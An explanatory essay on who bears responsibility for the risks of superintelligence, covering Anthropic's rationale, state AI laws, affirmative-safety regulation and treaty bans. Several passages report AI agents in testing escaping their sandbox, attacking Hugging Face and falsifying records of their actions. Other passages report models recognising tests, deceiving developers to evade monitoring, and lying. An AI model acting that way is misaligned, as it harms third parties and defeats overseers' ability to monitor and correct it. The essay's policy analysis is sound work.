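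Anthropic wrote that it should assume it may be in the worst case until it has sufficient evidence otherwise, and warned that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that three and a half years later, Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, thought Anthropic was trying its best. But he also thought it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

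Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems. But he doubts that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence, and he can't find Amodei's reasons for thinking they will. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build safely, but does not explain how it would know. By Anthropic's own account, the signs could be sudden and hard to spot. The company would have to recognise them while its staff, investors and customers were hoping for the next model.

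### Safety research and the most capable models

Anthropic says that it exists largely because safety research needs frontier models. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems challenge each other's answers to help a person judge them. Researchers need to learn how such methods change as models grow. If large models are dangerous, Anthropic expects that convincing evidence will come only from working with them. OpenAI similarly reported in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

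These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but their employer may not need to build them. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack learned a great deal about OpenAI's agents without working for OpenAI. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said his group uses leading models that anyone can download.

Outsiders do have serious disadvantages. The Hugging Face investigators, for instance, had little time and depended on OpenAI's invitation. People outside a company usually cannot change how it trains its largest models, so they cannot test whether a different method would have produced a safer one. Bengio acknowledges that insiders have vastly more information and resources. The premise is therefore strongest for research on training and weaker for testing finished models, because a government could require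 companies to give outsiders access to those models.

Safety research can also speed up the race by making models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. This can make the model better at following instructions, and so easier to control and sell. Anthropic counts the technique as safety research, but notes that others dispute this because it also has commercial value.

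OpenAI wrote in 2023 that safety and capability often have to advance together, but that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. This is a sensible test, but there is no agreed way to measure the ratio. Still, Amodei's reason for slowing down in September 2026 was that risk prevention needed time to keep up with capabilities. This suggests that even the developer best known for combining safety and capability work had not kept safety ahead.

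### Gradual release

OpenAI's 2023 plan was to release a series of increasingly powerful models instead of working in secret and then presenting the world with AGI. Each release would let people experience the benefits and problems while economies adjusted and governments wrote rules. Developers would learn from mistakes while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI hoped this would leave fewer situations in which humanity has only one chance to get something right.

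One argument for having careful developers at the frontier is that laboratory tests miss things. In the CFR interview, Amodei said that developers don't truly know what a model can do until a million people are using it. By watching how people misuse one model, developers may get early signs of what could go wrong with the next. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has described AI agents as a "practice run" for AGI, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). That same month, he said society had only a few years left to prepare.

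Releasing models in small steps gives people time to adapt only if the steps are far enough apart. A hospital or a parliament may take years to respond to a model that its developer replaces within months. OpenAI acknowledged that the last stages of the transition would probably go quickly even if the early ones were slow. It thought a slower transition would be easier to make safe, and that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments, a form of coordination that gradual release cannot replace.

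Public releases also reveal little about what happens inside a company. If AI systems start to design their successors, a developer could have much stronger models internally than any it has released. The July 2026 incidents happened in testing, when outsiders had no chance to adapt to the agents involved.

Each release can also make rivals hurry, and OpenAI's plan listed accelerating an unsafe race among the dangers that could lead the company to change its approach to releases. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Amodei told CFR that Anthropic delayed the release by about six months, partly to avoid starting a race, and that the delay had real commercial costs. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The episode is evidence that a careful company can hold back, but that holding back alone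 may do little to slow others.

### The race to the top

A company that wants to change its rivals' behaviour has to give them a reason to behave well. Amodei's best example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so a rival may copy the practice just to stop losing them. Customers and journalists sometimes create similar pressure.

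Anthropic can point to several cases that fit this account. It was the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous, and Amodei told CFR that other companies followed within months. It also spent about four years studying what happens inside AI models before the work had any commercial value, and published the results for others to use. More recently, first Anthropic and then OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-level access, though Mowshowitz reports that they have not fully delivered it.

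The order of events doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the changes. Its rivals may have adopted similar policies because governments and the public were pressuring all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete for the same people and watch each other closely, so the years since Amodei left OpenAI are a poor test of whether Anthropic caused the changes, though he described them as almost a side-by-side experiment in two ways of building AI. Mowshowitz raises a smaller problem with the recruitment example. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them, giving other companies a false impression, though he thinks the effects are usually good.

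Recruitment is most likely to spread practices that candidates can see and that rivals can easily copy. Slowing down is neither easy nor attractive for a rival that hopes to take the lead. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. In November, Amodei wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution.

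The claim about influence therefore has to include influence over the law. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes commercial success as a way to influence policy as well as to pay for research. The results have been mixed. In January 2026 Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even Anthropic's modest proposals for regulation and chip export controls. But Karpf notes that two of his competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, responded favourably to his September essay.

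A company with enough money to influence the law also has a reason to limit what the law requires of it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken two state AI safety bills, California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight. One of its objections is that Anthropic opposed enforcement before any harm had occurred. Amodei says the company has consistently favoured cautious rules based on evidence. Both accounts can fit the same lobbying, since a rule that waits for evidence of harm also demands less of developers.

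### What a careful competitor does to the race

The case for taking part has to include the effect of adding another competitor. Andy Matuschak, in his published notes on Anthropic's 2023 document, finds the document unpersuasive because it doesn't discuss incentives. He argues that founders, investors and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, and that a company that expects to resist those incentives owes readers a detailed explanation of how. The pressures have grown since then. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, records that Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round in 2021 and $3.5 billion in a single round in early 2025. Anthropic once held Claude back to avoid starting a race, but by Karpf's account it was leading one in September 2026.

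A careful company can raise the risk of catastrophe by joining the race, even if it is safer than all its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 30% if only careless companies compete, and would be 20% if a careful company built the decisive system. If a careful company enters and has a one in three chance of building that system, the overall risk falls to about 27%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and adds four percentage points, the risk rises to almost 31%, which is higher than if the company had stayed out.

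The race to the top could reverse that result. If the careless companies copied enough good practice to reduce their risk from 30% to 25%, the total would fall to about 27%, even with the four points added for haste. Anthropic's case therefore depends heavily on how much its rivals learn from it and on how safe its own models are. Nobody has measured this influence or how much risk the extra haste adds.

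Even a favourable result would leave the world very dangerous. Mowshowitz thinks the "top" to which Anthropic wants to lead its rivals is still badly inadequate, so he sees little value in encouraging them to race towards both safety and superintelligence. He also notes that Amodei accepts that a company can lead on safety from second place. If so, Anthropic does not need the most capable model to lead on safety, although it may need to stay close enough for recruits and rivals to pay attention.

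Taking part can also make building AI look acceptable. When people who think AI might kill everyone build it anyway, others may conclude that the danger isn't very serious or that the careful people have it under control, which could weaken support for laws that would bind everyone. But warnings from inside the industry can be unusually persuasive. Coxon's resignation announcement drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, and an outsider's post would probably have drawn fewer.

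### Leaving or staying

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general ability. When he resigned on 8 September 2026, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build the technology themselves.

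Stanciuc stresses that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. Coxon thought it was inadequate for the pressure they were under, and that private companies should not decide alone to develop such powerful systems. Mint reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but worried about what it would do as the pressure grew. He left after only four months, before he was entitled to any of his shares, so he had no financial reason to promote the company but also little time to observe it.

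In October, Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. He rejects both the argument that the United States must reach recursive self-improvement before China and each company's claim that it alone would use the technology morally. He thinks no country or company is ready to build such AI safely, so the possibility that someone else might build it first is no excuse. He doubts that sufficient regulation will arrive in time, and thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough. Anthropic's stock market listing in November made many of its employees rich. Asked about this in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he said that researchers who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing.

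The best argument for staying is that the company will probably continue without the employees who leave. Someone will decide how to train the next model and whether its test results are good enough, and it would be better if that person took the danger of extinction seriously. If everyone who shares that concern left, the people least worried about extinction would run the tests. Employees can also stay without keeping quiet, as Hubinger did when he said publicly that Coxon was right about the danger and remained in his job.

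This reply works better for some jobs than for others. A safety researcher can accept that the company should not exist and still think that, while it does, their work makes its models less dangerous. A pretraining researcher such as Coxon makes the models more capable, and so has to believe the whole argument for the company, including that its presence does more good than the extra speed does harm. A safety researcher's position is harder to defend if their work mainly helps the company release models sooner. They would need some power to delay a release, or at least to tell outsiders when managers ignore them.

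There are also other places to work. Benton was moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of companies' AI systems. Bengio has founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. That is a large sum for safety research, but in early 2025 Amodei was already describing frontier companies' research spending in billions. LawZero may not have a safer design ready before those companies build human-level AI with their present methods, and Bengio says it lacks time and people.

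## The case that governments hold the responsibility

Those who assign the responsibility to governments argue that only a state can set rules that bind every company. An employee who resigns can change one company at most, and a company that stops building cannot make its rivals stop. Proponents also argue that the worst harms would fall on people outside the companies, and that only public bodies can claim to act for everyone affected.

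### Why the duty would fall on governments

Customers can refuse a product they consider unsafe, but much of the harm from a frontier model could fall on people who never chose to deal with its developer. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack it. Saeri and colleagues describe the resulting incentive as moral hazard, in which someone takes more risk because others will suffer the consequences. When a developer delays a model to make it safer, it pays for the delay, but other people get most of the benefit.

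The usual remedy is to make companies pay for the damage they do. This works badly for catastrophes, because a company worth $100 billion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most 1% of it. After an existential catastrophe, nobody would be left to sue. Preventing the worst outcomes therefore requires setting conditions that apply before any harm occurs and penalizing companies that ignore them.

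Competition is the reason to give this responsibility to a state instead of an industry association. Two companies might both prefer to spend longer on testing, yet each could lose customers by doing so alone. If a law requires both to test longer, neither gains by skipping it. The companies could promise each other to do the same, but neither could punish a rival that broke its promise, and a new competitor would not have promised anything.

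A state can regulate companies based elsewhere by setting conditions for access to its market. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, New York's law covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state, wherever those companies are based. The law cannot bind a foreign laboratory that does no business there. The need to bind every rival is therefore an argument for international agreements as well as national laws.

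Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Engineers can estimate how often a safeguard will fail, but engineering expertise can't settle whether a faster cure is worth a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. If a government decides badly, voters can remove it and courts can sometimes overrule it. OpenAI's leaders accepted much of this argument in 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that they wanted an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect the most powerful systems, within limits that the public would set democratically.

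However, governments only imperfectly represent the people affected by AI. The US government has the most direct authority over most frontier developers, but only Americans, about 4% of the world's population, can vote it out, and future generations cannot vote at all. A government may have a better claim than a company to decide for its own citizens, but still lack the consent of everyone else it puts at risk.

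### How experts divide the responsibility

In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts from 37 countries rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). General-purpose AI developers and governance bodies received median scores of 4 or 5 for most of the 24 risks. Members of the public and others affected by AI usually received 2 or 3.

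The researchers counted a result as consensus only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% matched it exactly. Developers' high scores met this test for most risks. One participant thought governance bodies had even more responsibility than companies because "it ultimately falls on them to protect the public".

The scale let experts call several actors primarily responsible, so the scores do not show who should act first when a company and a government disagree. Each actor also received a single score that combined ability, obligation and causal influence, so a 5 for governments could mean that they ought to act even if they are not yet able to.

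The panel was also not a representative sample of AI experts. Some members nominated themselves, 79% came from Europe or North America, and the researchers deliberately recruited governance specialists, who may be more inclined than engineers to see a role for government. The survey is reasonable evidence that specialists expect governments to act, but it gives little help in choosing a law because the researchers did not ask which policies would work.

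### What governments would have to do

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) set out an ambitious version of the duty in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They want governments to find out what frontier developers are doing before a model reaches the public. Developers would register their most powerful systems and report incidents, and the law would protect employees who raised concerns. Outside auditors would have access to a model from the start of its development and could retrain it to look for hidden abilities.

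The proposal would also make developers legally responsible for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, including harm that foreseeably results from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour nobody can predict. A company could not escape responsibility just by showing that it had not expected what its model did.

"Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress" proposes that governments be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, limit what those systems may do on their own, and halt development if worrying abilities appear. Strict rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain milestones, and relax if progress slowed. People who disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive could then support the same law, because its strictest requirements would apply only if the more alarming forecasts proved right.

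A law triggered by AI milestones needs a reliable way to tell when AI has reached one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails at a task in a test may succeed under slightly different conditions. A government that waited for proof of danger could therefore act too late, so Bengio and colleagues want to require developers to prove that their plans are safe.

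### Making the developer prove safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a method of regulation. A regulator would name the main dangers and set an acceptable level of risk for each. Before building or releasing a high-risk system, the developer would have to show that the system's risks stayed below those levels. A lack of evidence would therefore count against the developer, whereas many ordinary products can stay on sale until someone shows that they are dangerous.

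Nuclear regulators already work this way. Wasil and colleagues cite a requirement that damage to a reactor's core be expected less than once in 10,000 years. To show this, engineers list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each will happen, and multiply by the chance that the safeguards fail. In a hypothetical reactor where a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 200, that sequence damages the core once in 200,000 years. The engineers add up the frequencies of all such sequences and compare the total with the limit. If they cannot support an important number with tests or operating records, the regulator has a reason to refuse approval.

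For AI, Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting the probability of systems escaping human control to 1 in 100,000, with the same limit for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and a limit of 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. These figures are only illustrations and don't specify a time period. A real rule would need one, because a risk of 1 in 100,000 for each new model adds up differently from the same risk each year.

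The developer could support its case with three kinds of technical evidence: how the model behaves, what happens inside it, and how the company trained it. Evidence about the company would also count, including whether it could prevent theft of the model and respond quickly in an emergency. Wasil and colleagues contrast this with the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which companies may ignore and which sets no limit on acceptable risk.

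The nuclear calculation is hard to repeat for AI. Reactor engineers have decades of records and understand the physics well. They also try to design safeguards that won't all fail for the same reason, whereas a capable AI system might deliberately defeat several. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around the barriers meant to isolate them and developed a way to falsify the record of their actions. Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards would underestimate this kind of risk.

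Many researchers also think the risk is far above the proposed limits. The median estimate of 10% in the latest AI Impacts survey is 10,000 times Wasil and colleagues' illustrative limit for loss of control, although the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on the inner workings of AI models that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case. A regulator that took the limit literally might have to refuse every application to build superintelligence.

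Supporters of affirmative safety can accept that consequence, since the method is meant to hold back systems that nobody can show to be safe. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can more easily show that a model is safe if it cannot do very much. The requirement would then slow development most where the danger was greatest.

### A model based on aviation

Industry leaders have moved some way towards this position. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. He had previously focused on transparency laws because he thought detailed rules written too early would miss the main dangers. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that frontier AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security.

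Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model's release if it judged the risk unacceptable based on the tests. The testers could belong to a government agency or to private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

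Amodei's proposal differs from affirmative safety when the tests are inconclusive. He would allow the government to block a model it found too dangerous, which may leave a developer free to release one that nobody understands well enough to judge. Under affirmative safety, the developer would have to wait. The difference matters more as models get better at recognising tests, because a clean result is then weaker evidence of safety.

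A power to block releases would also have done little about the incidents of July 2026, which happened during testing. An unreleased AI model can attack another company, so it is more dangerous to the public than an aircraft in a hangar. This is a good reason to regulate development as well as release, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 and Amodei came to accept by November.

### The laws that bind developers now

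In the United States, the states have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their strictest requirements apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain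 weapons, serious crimes that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades control.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not punish safety staff who disclose a serious danger. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, which a new state office will enforce, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits. Neither the developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result.

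| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Independent audit | Maximum fine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | Not required | $1 million per violation | AGORA |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The Paypers |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits required from 2028 | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Morrison Foerster |

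These laws require much less than affirmative safety would. California sets no limit on acceptable risk and does not approve models before release. A developer chooses its own thresholds for danger and writes its own rules, which the state can fine it for breaking. The maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the Hugging Face attack. Most types of incident that the law covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so lawyers could dispute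 whether that exception applies. A reporting law would be more useful if it clearly covered near misses.

State laws can still influence national practice. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". But Pozza, Scott and White note that New York's separate standard conflicts with the Trump administration's preference for one federal law. California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could replace it with something stronger or weaker.

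No equivalent rule binds every country. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will seek agreement on it while it chairs the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. If countries adopt it as a statement of principles, each will still have to decide whether to pass and enforce a law.

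### California's suit against OpenAI

Governments can also use older laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's rules against unfair business practices and public nuisances. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

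Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also says it has worked openly to understand and correct the behaviour.

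California wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every proven violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalty would be only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The state's other demands could matter much more. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

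Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a nuisance partly because it puts the public and critical infrastructure at risk. This claim is especially important for the argument about public responsibility because, if the court agrees, a judge could order safer testing before a larger disaster. Bonta's claims are still allegations, and lawsuits are a slow way to supervise companies that release new models every few months. Lawsuits also depend on officials learning about incidents, and Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

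### Whether companies would control their regulators

One objection is that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves, a problem known as regulatory capture. Critics can point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a less strict bill, SB 53, the next year. KQED reports that supporters of SB 53 had softened it to overcome industry opposition, and a California Assembly analysis described it as "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

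New York's law changed in a similar way. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the governor approved weaker duties than the legislature had passed, after pressure from the technology industry. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records that an amendment then cut the maximum fines by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

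Governments can also come to depend on the companies they regulate. AI-related firms in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. About half was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. An official who shut down a leading developer's main project might also have to replace lost state revenue that helps fund schools.

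Capture can make rules too strict as well as too weak. A large company may welcome expensive tests because smaller competitors cannot afford them. The state laws limit this problem by imposing their heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Amodei's proposal would apply above a threshold of computing power, so its effect on competition would depend on where the government set that threshold and who paid for the tests.

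The usual reply to the capture objection is that self-regulation already gives companies complete control of the rules. A weakened law can still create duties that a court will enforce, and the state that gained most from AI investment was willing to sue OpenAI. Even so, Saeri and colleagues warn that competition tempts developers to take less care and to lobby for weaker rules. If the lobbying succeeds, company safeguards and public oversight could fail together. This risk is a reason to make auditors and regulators financially independent, and to expect less from public oversight until they are.

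### Whether officials know enough

Amodei takes seriously the argument, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to manage. A law may therefore target the wrong danger if it is written early and have little effect if it is written late.

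Anthropic has had this problem with its own voluntary rules. Amodei says a fixed list of requirements can easily leave 95% of the effort going to the ones that matter very little, while some of the biggest risks are missing. A company can rewrite its policy in weeks, but changing a statute may take years. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he worried that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

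Bengio and colleagues also doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise to evaluate frontier models. They would have each developer write the safety case for its own system, which it knows best, and have officials check it for missing evidence and bad reasoning. This requires fewer experts than investigating every model from the beginning, but the government still needs people skilled enough to notice when a company is wrong.

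Britain's AISI shows that a public body can recruit people with technical skill. It found serious misconduct by Mythos 5 and helped identify the cause. But that skill did not prevent a basic failure of supervision, as AISI's own test gave the agents internet access without adequate monitoring. New York's new evaluation centre begins with $55 million in donations and capital, far less than the billions that frontier companies spend on research.

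Companies know more than governments, but they have worse incentives and gaps in their own knowledge. OpenAI, for example, did not foresee what its agents would do in July. Governments' lack of expertise is therefore a reason for rules that agencies can update quickly and that require developers to produce evidence, not for leaving the decision to companies.

### Whether states would misuse the power

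The most serious objection is that governments may themselves be dangerous. Unlike a company, a government can change the law to permit its misuse of powerful AI, and it already has an army and a police force. Amodei worries about automated drones obeying orders that human soldiers would refuse, and about AI that can infer the intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available data. SB 53 does not address lawful uses of this kind by the federal government, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes them.

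The power to block a model could also give officials improper influence over its developer. A government might delay approval until a company agreed to help with surveillance, or favour a company whose owners supported the ruling party. Amodei therefore wants to limit the blocking power to the four dangers he names and add protections against political favouritism. He would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and give people facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's own.

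Supporters of regulation can reply that inspecting AI is different from owning it. An aviation regulator can ground an airliner without owning a fleet, and an AI regulator could have the power to stop a model without the right to use it for policing or war. Leaving developers unregulated would not keep powerful AI away from the state, since the army and the police could still buy it.

Governments also compete with one another. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies, militaries and governments may all neglect safety to gain an advantage. A government that expects AI to decide the next war may be lenient with its own developers, or build dangerous systems in secret. National regulation can end a race between domestic companies without ending the one between countries.

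Amodei concludes that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of very powerful AI, and that both need checks on their power. His conclusion supports giving governments a duty to supervise developers, but not a monopoly on the technology. The checks he proposes rely on courts and legislatures that can overrule the people in charge, and authoritarian states lack such institutions.

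## The case against building superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

Opponents of building superintelligence think that careful companies and good laws cannot make it safe, because nobody yet knows how to control it. Regulators could inspect every developer and still approve an uncontrollable system. Opponents therefore argue that the people responsible for the transition should not build superintelligence, and should stop others from building it, until someone knows how to control it.

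People who make this case argue that nobody can check in advance what a system far more capable than its makers will do, that the first serious failure may be final, and that humanity can still have the benefits later. Most of them don't object to AI in general.

### Why waiting might be the responsible choice

A modern AI model gets its behaviour from an automatic training process that sets hundreds of billions of numbers or more, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can tell from these numbers why the model made a choice or how it will act in unfamiliar circumstances. This is one reason why Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build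 superintelligence.

Developers judge a model mainly by observing it. This is less reliable when the model can recognise a test or falsify the record of its actions, as some models did in 2026. Scher and colleagues add that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving answers developers try to block, and models still cheat and lie. The hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

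Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks people would fail to control a superintelligence even if it were obedient. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) compares the problem to that of a chief executive whose whole staff works a hundred times faster than the executive does. He argues that the gap in understanding would be even wider with superintelligence, and likens a person giving it orders to a fern running General Motors.

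The comparison to a fern and an executive leaves out the fact that developers shape the systems they build. People can also check some work they could not have done themselves, for example by using a simple program to check a proof that an AI has found. But a plan whose effects take years to appear is much harder to check. Aguirre says only that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", because the formal results are incomplete. He hopes that a very different kind of AI might have safety properties that people could prove.

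AI companies hope to use AI to do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today. However, the first human-level systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. Researchers would also need those systems to be aligned already, or need a way to get honest work out of systems that were not.

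Opponents differ over how likely disaster is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, who leads it, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since nuclear regulators and others act on risks hundreds of times less likely.

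The lower figure, 10%, is easier to defend and could justify a ban, but it may not persuade every government to want one. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might accept a 5% chance of killing everyone for a 95% chance of great wealth and power. They still expect countries to keep to a ban, because they think leaders who understood the danger would see building superintelligence as suicide.

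Aguirre writes that if humanity waits until it can build AGI safely, "almost everyone" will still enjoy the rewards. The exceptions include people who die during the delay.

### An unlimited ban on advanced AI

Yudkowsky and Soares want a global treaty that covers both advanced AI and the computing infrastructure that could produce it. They published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* as an illustration, noting that they are not policymakers. Under *Article I*, countries that joined could run some AI far weaker than superintelligence under international supervision. Countries that did not join could not own unsupervised AI chips or chip factories that might lead to superintelligence.

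The treaty would have unlimited duration. According to *Article XV*, a country could leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year, it would help inspectors certify that it would be unable to build dangerous AI after leaving. The remaining members would still enforce the ban on a country that had left, by military action if all else failed.

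Scher and colleagues turned this idea into a detailed agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a limit of 10^23 operations for post-training, the training a model receives after its main training run. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

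These limits are far below the computation used to train today's frontier models. California's SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, 100 times the level at which MIRI would prohibit training. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to the research group Epoch AI. People could keep using existing models that were safe, and developers could still build specialised systems, such as for self-driving cars.

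The agreement would also restrict research into better AI methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would have to approve its training. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the requirement about sevenfold. Unless research slowed down, inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider neither clearly possible nor morally desirable.

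They acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, give up America's technological lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets through inspections. They also think restricting research is normally a bad idea.

### A prohibition with conditions

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter proposal that does not cover chips or treaties. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

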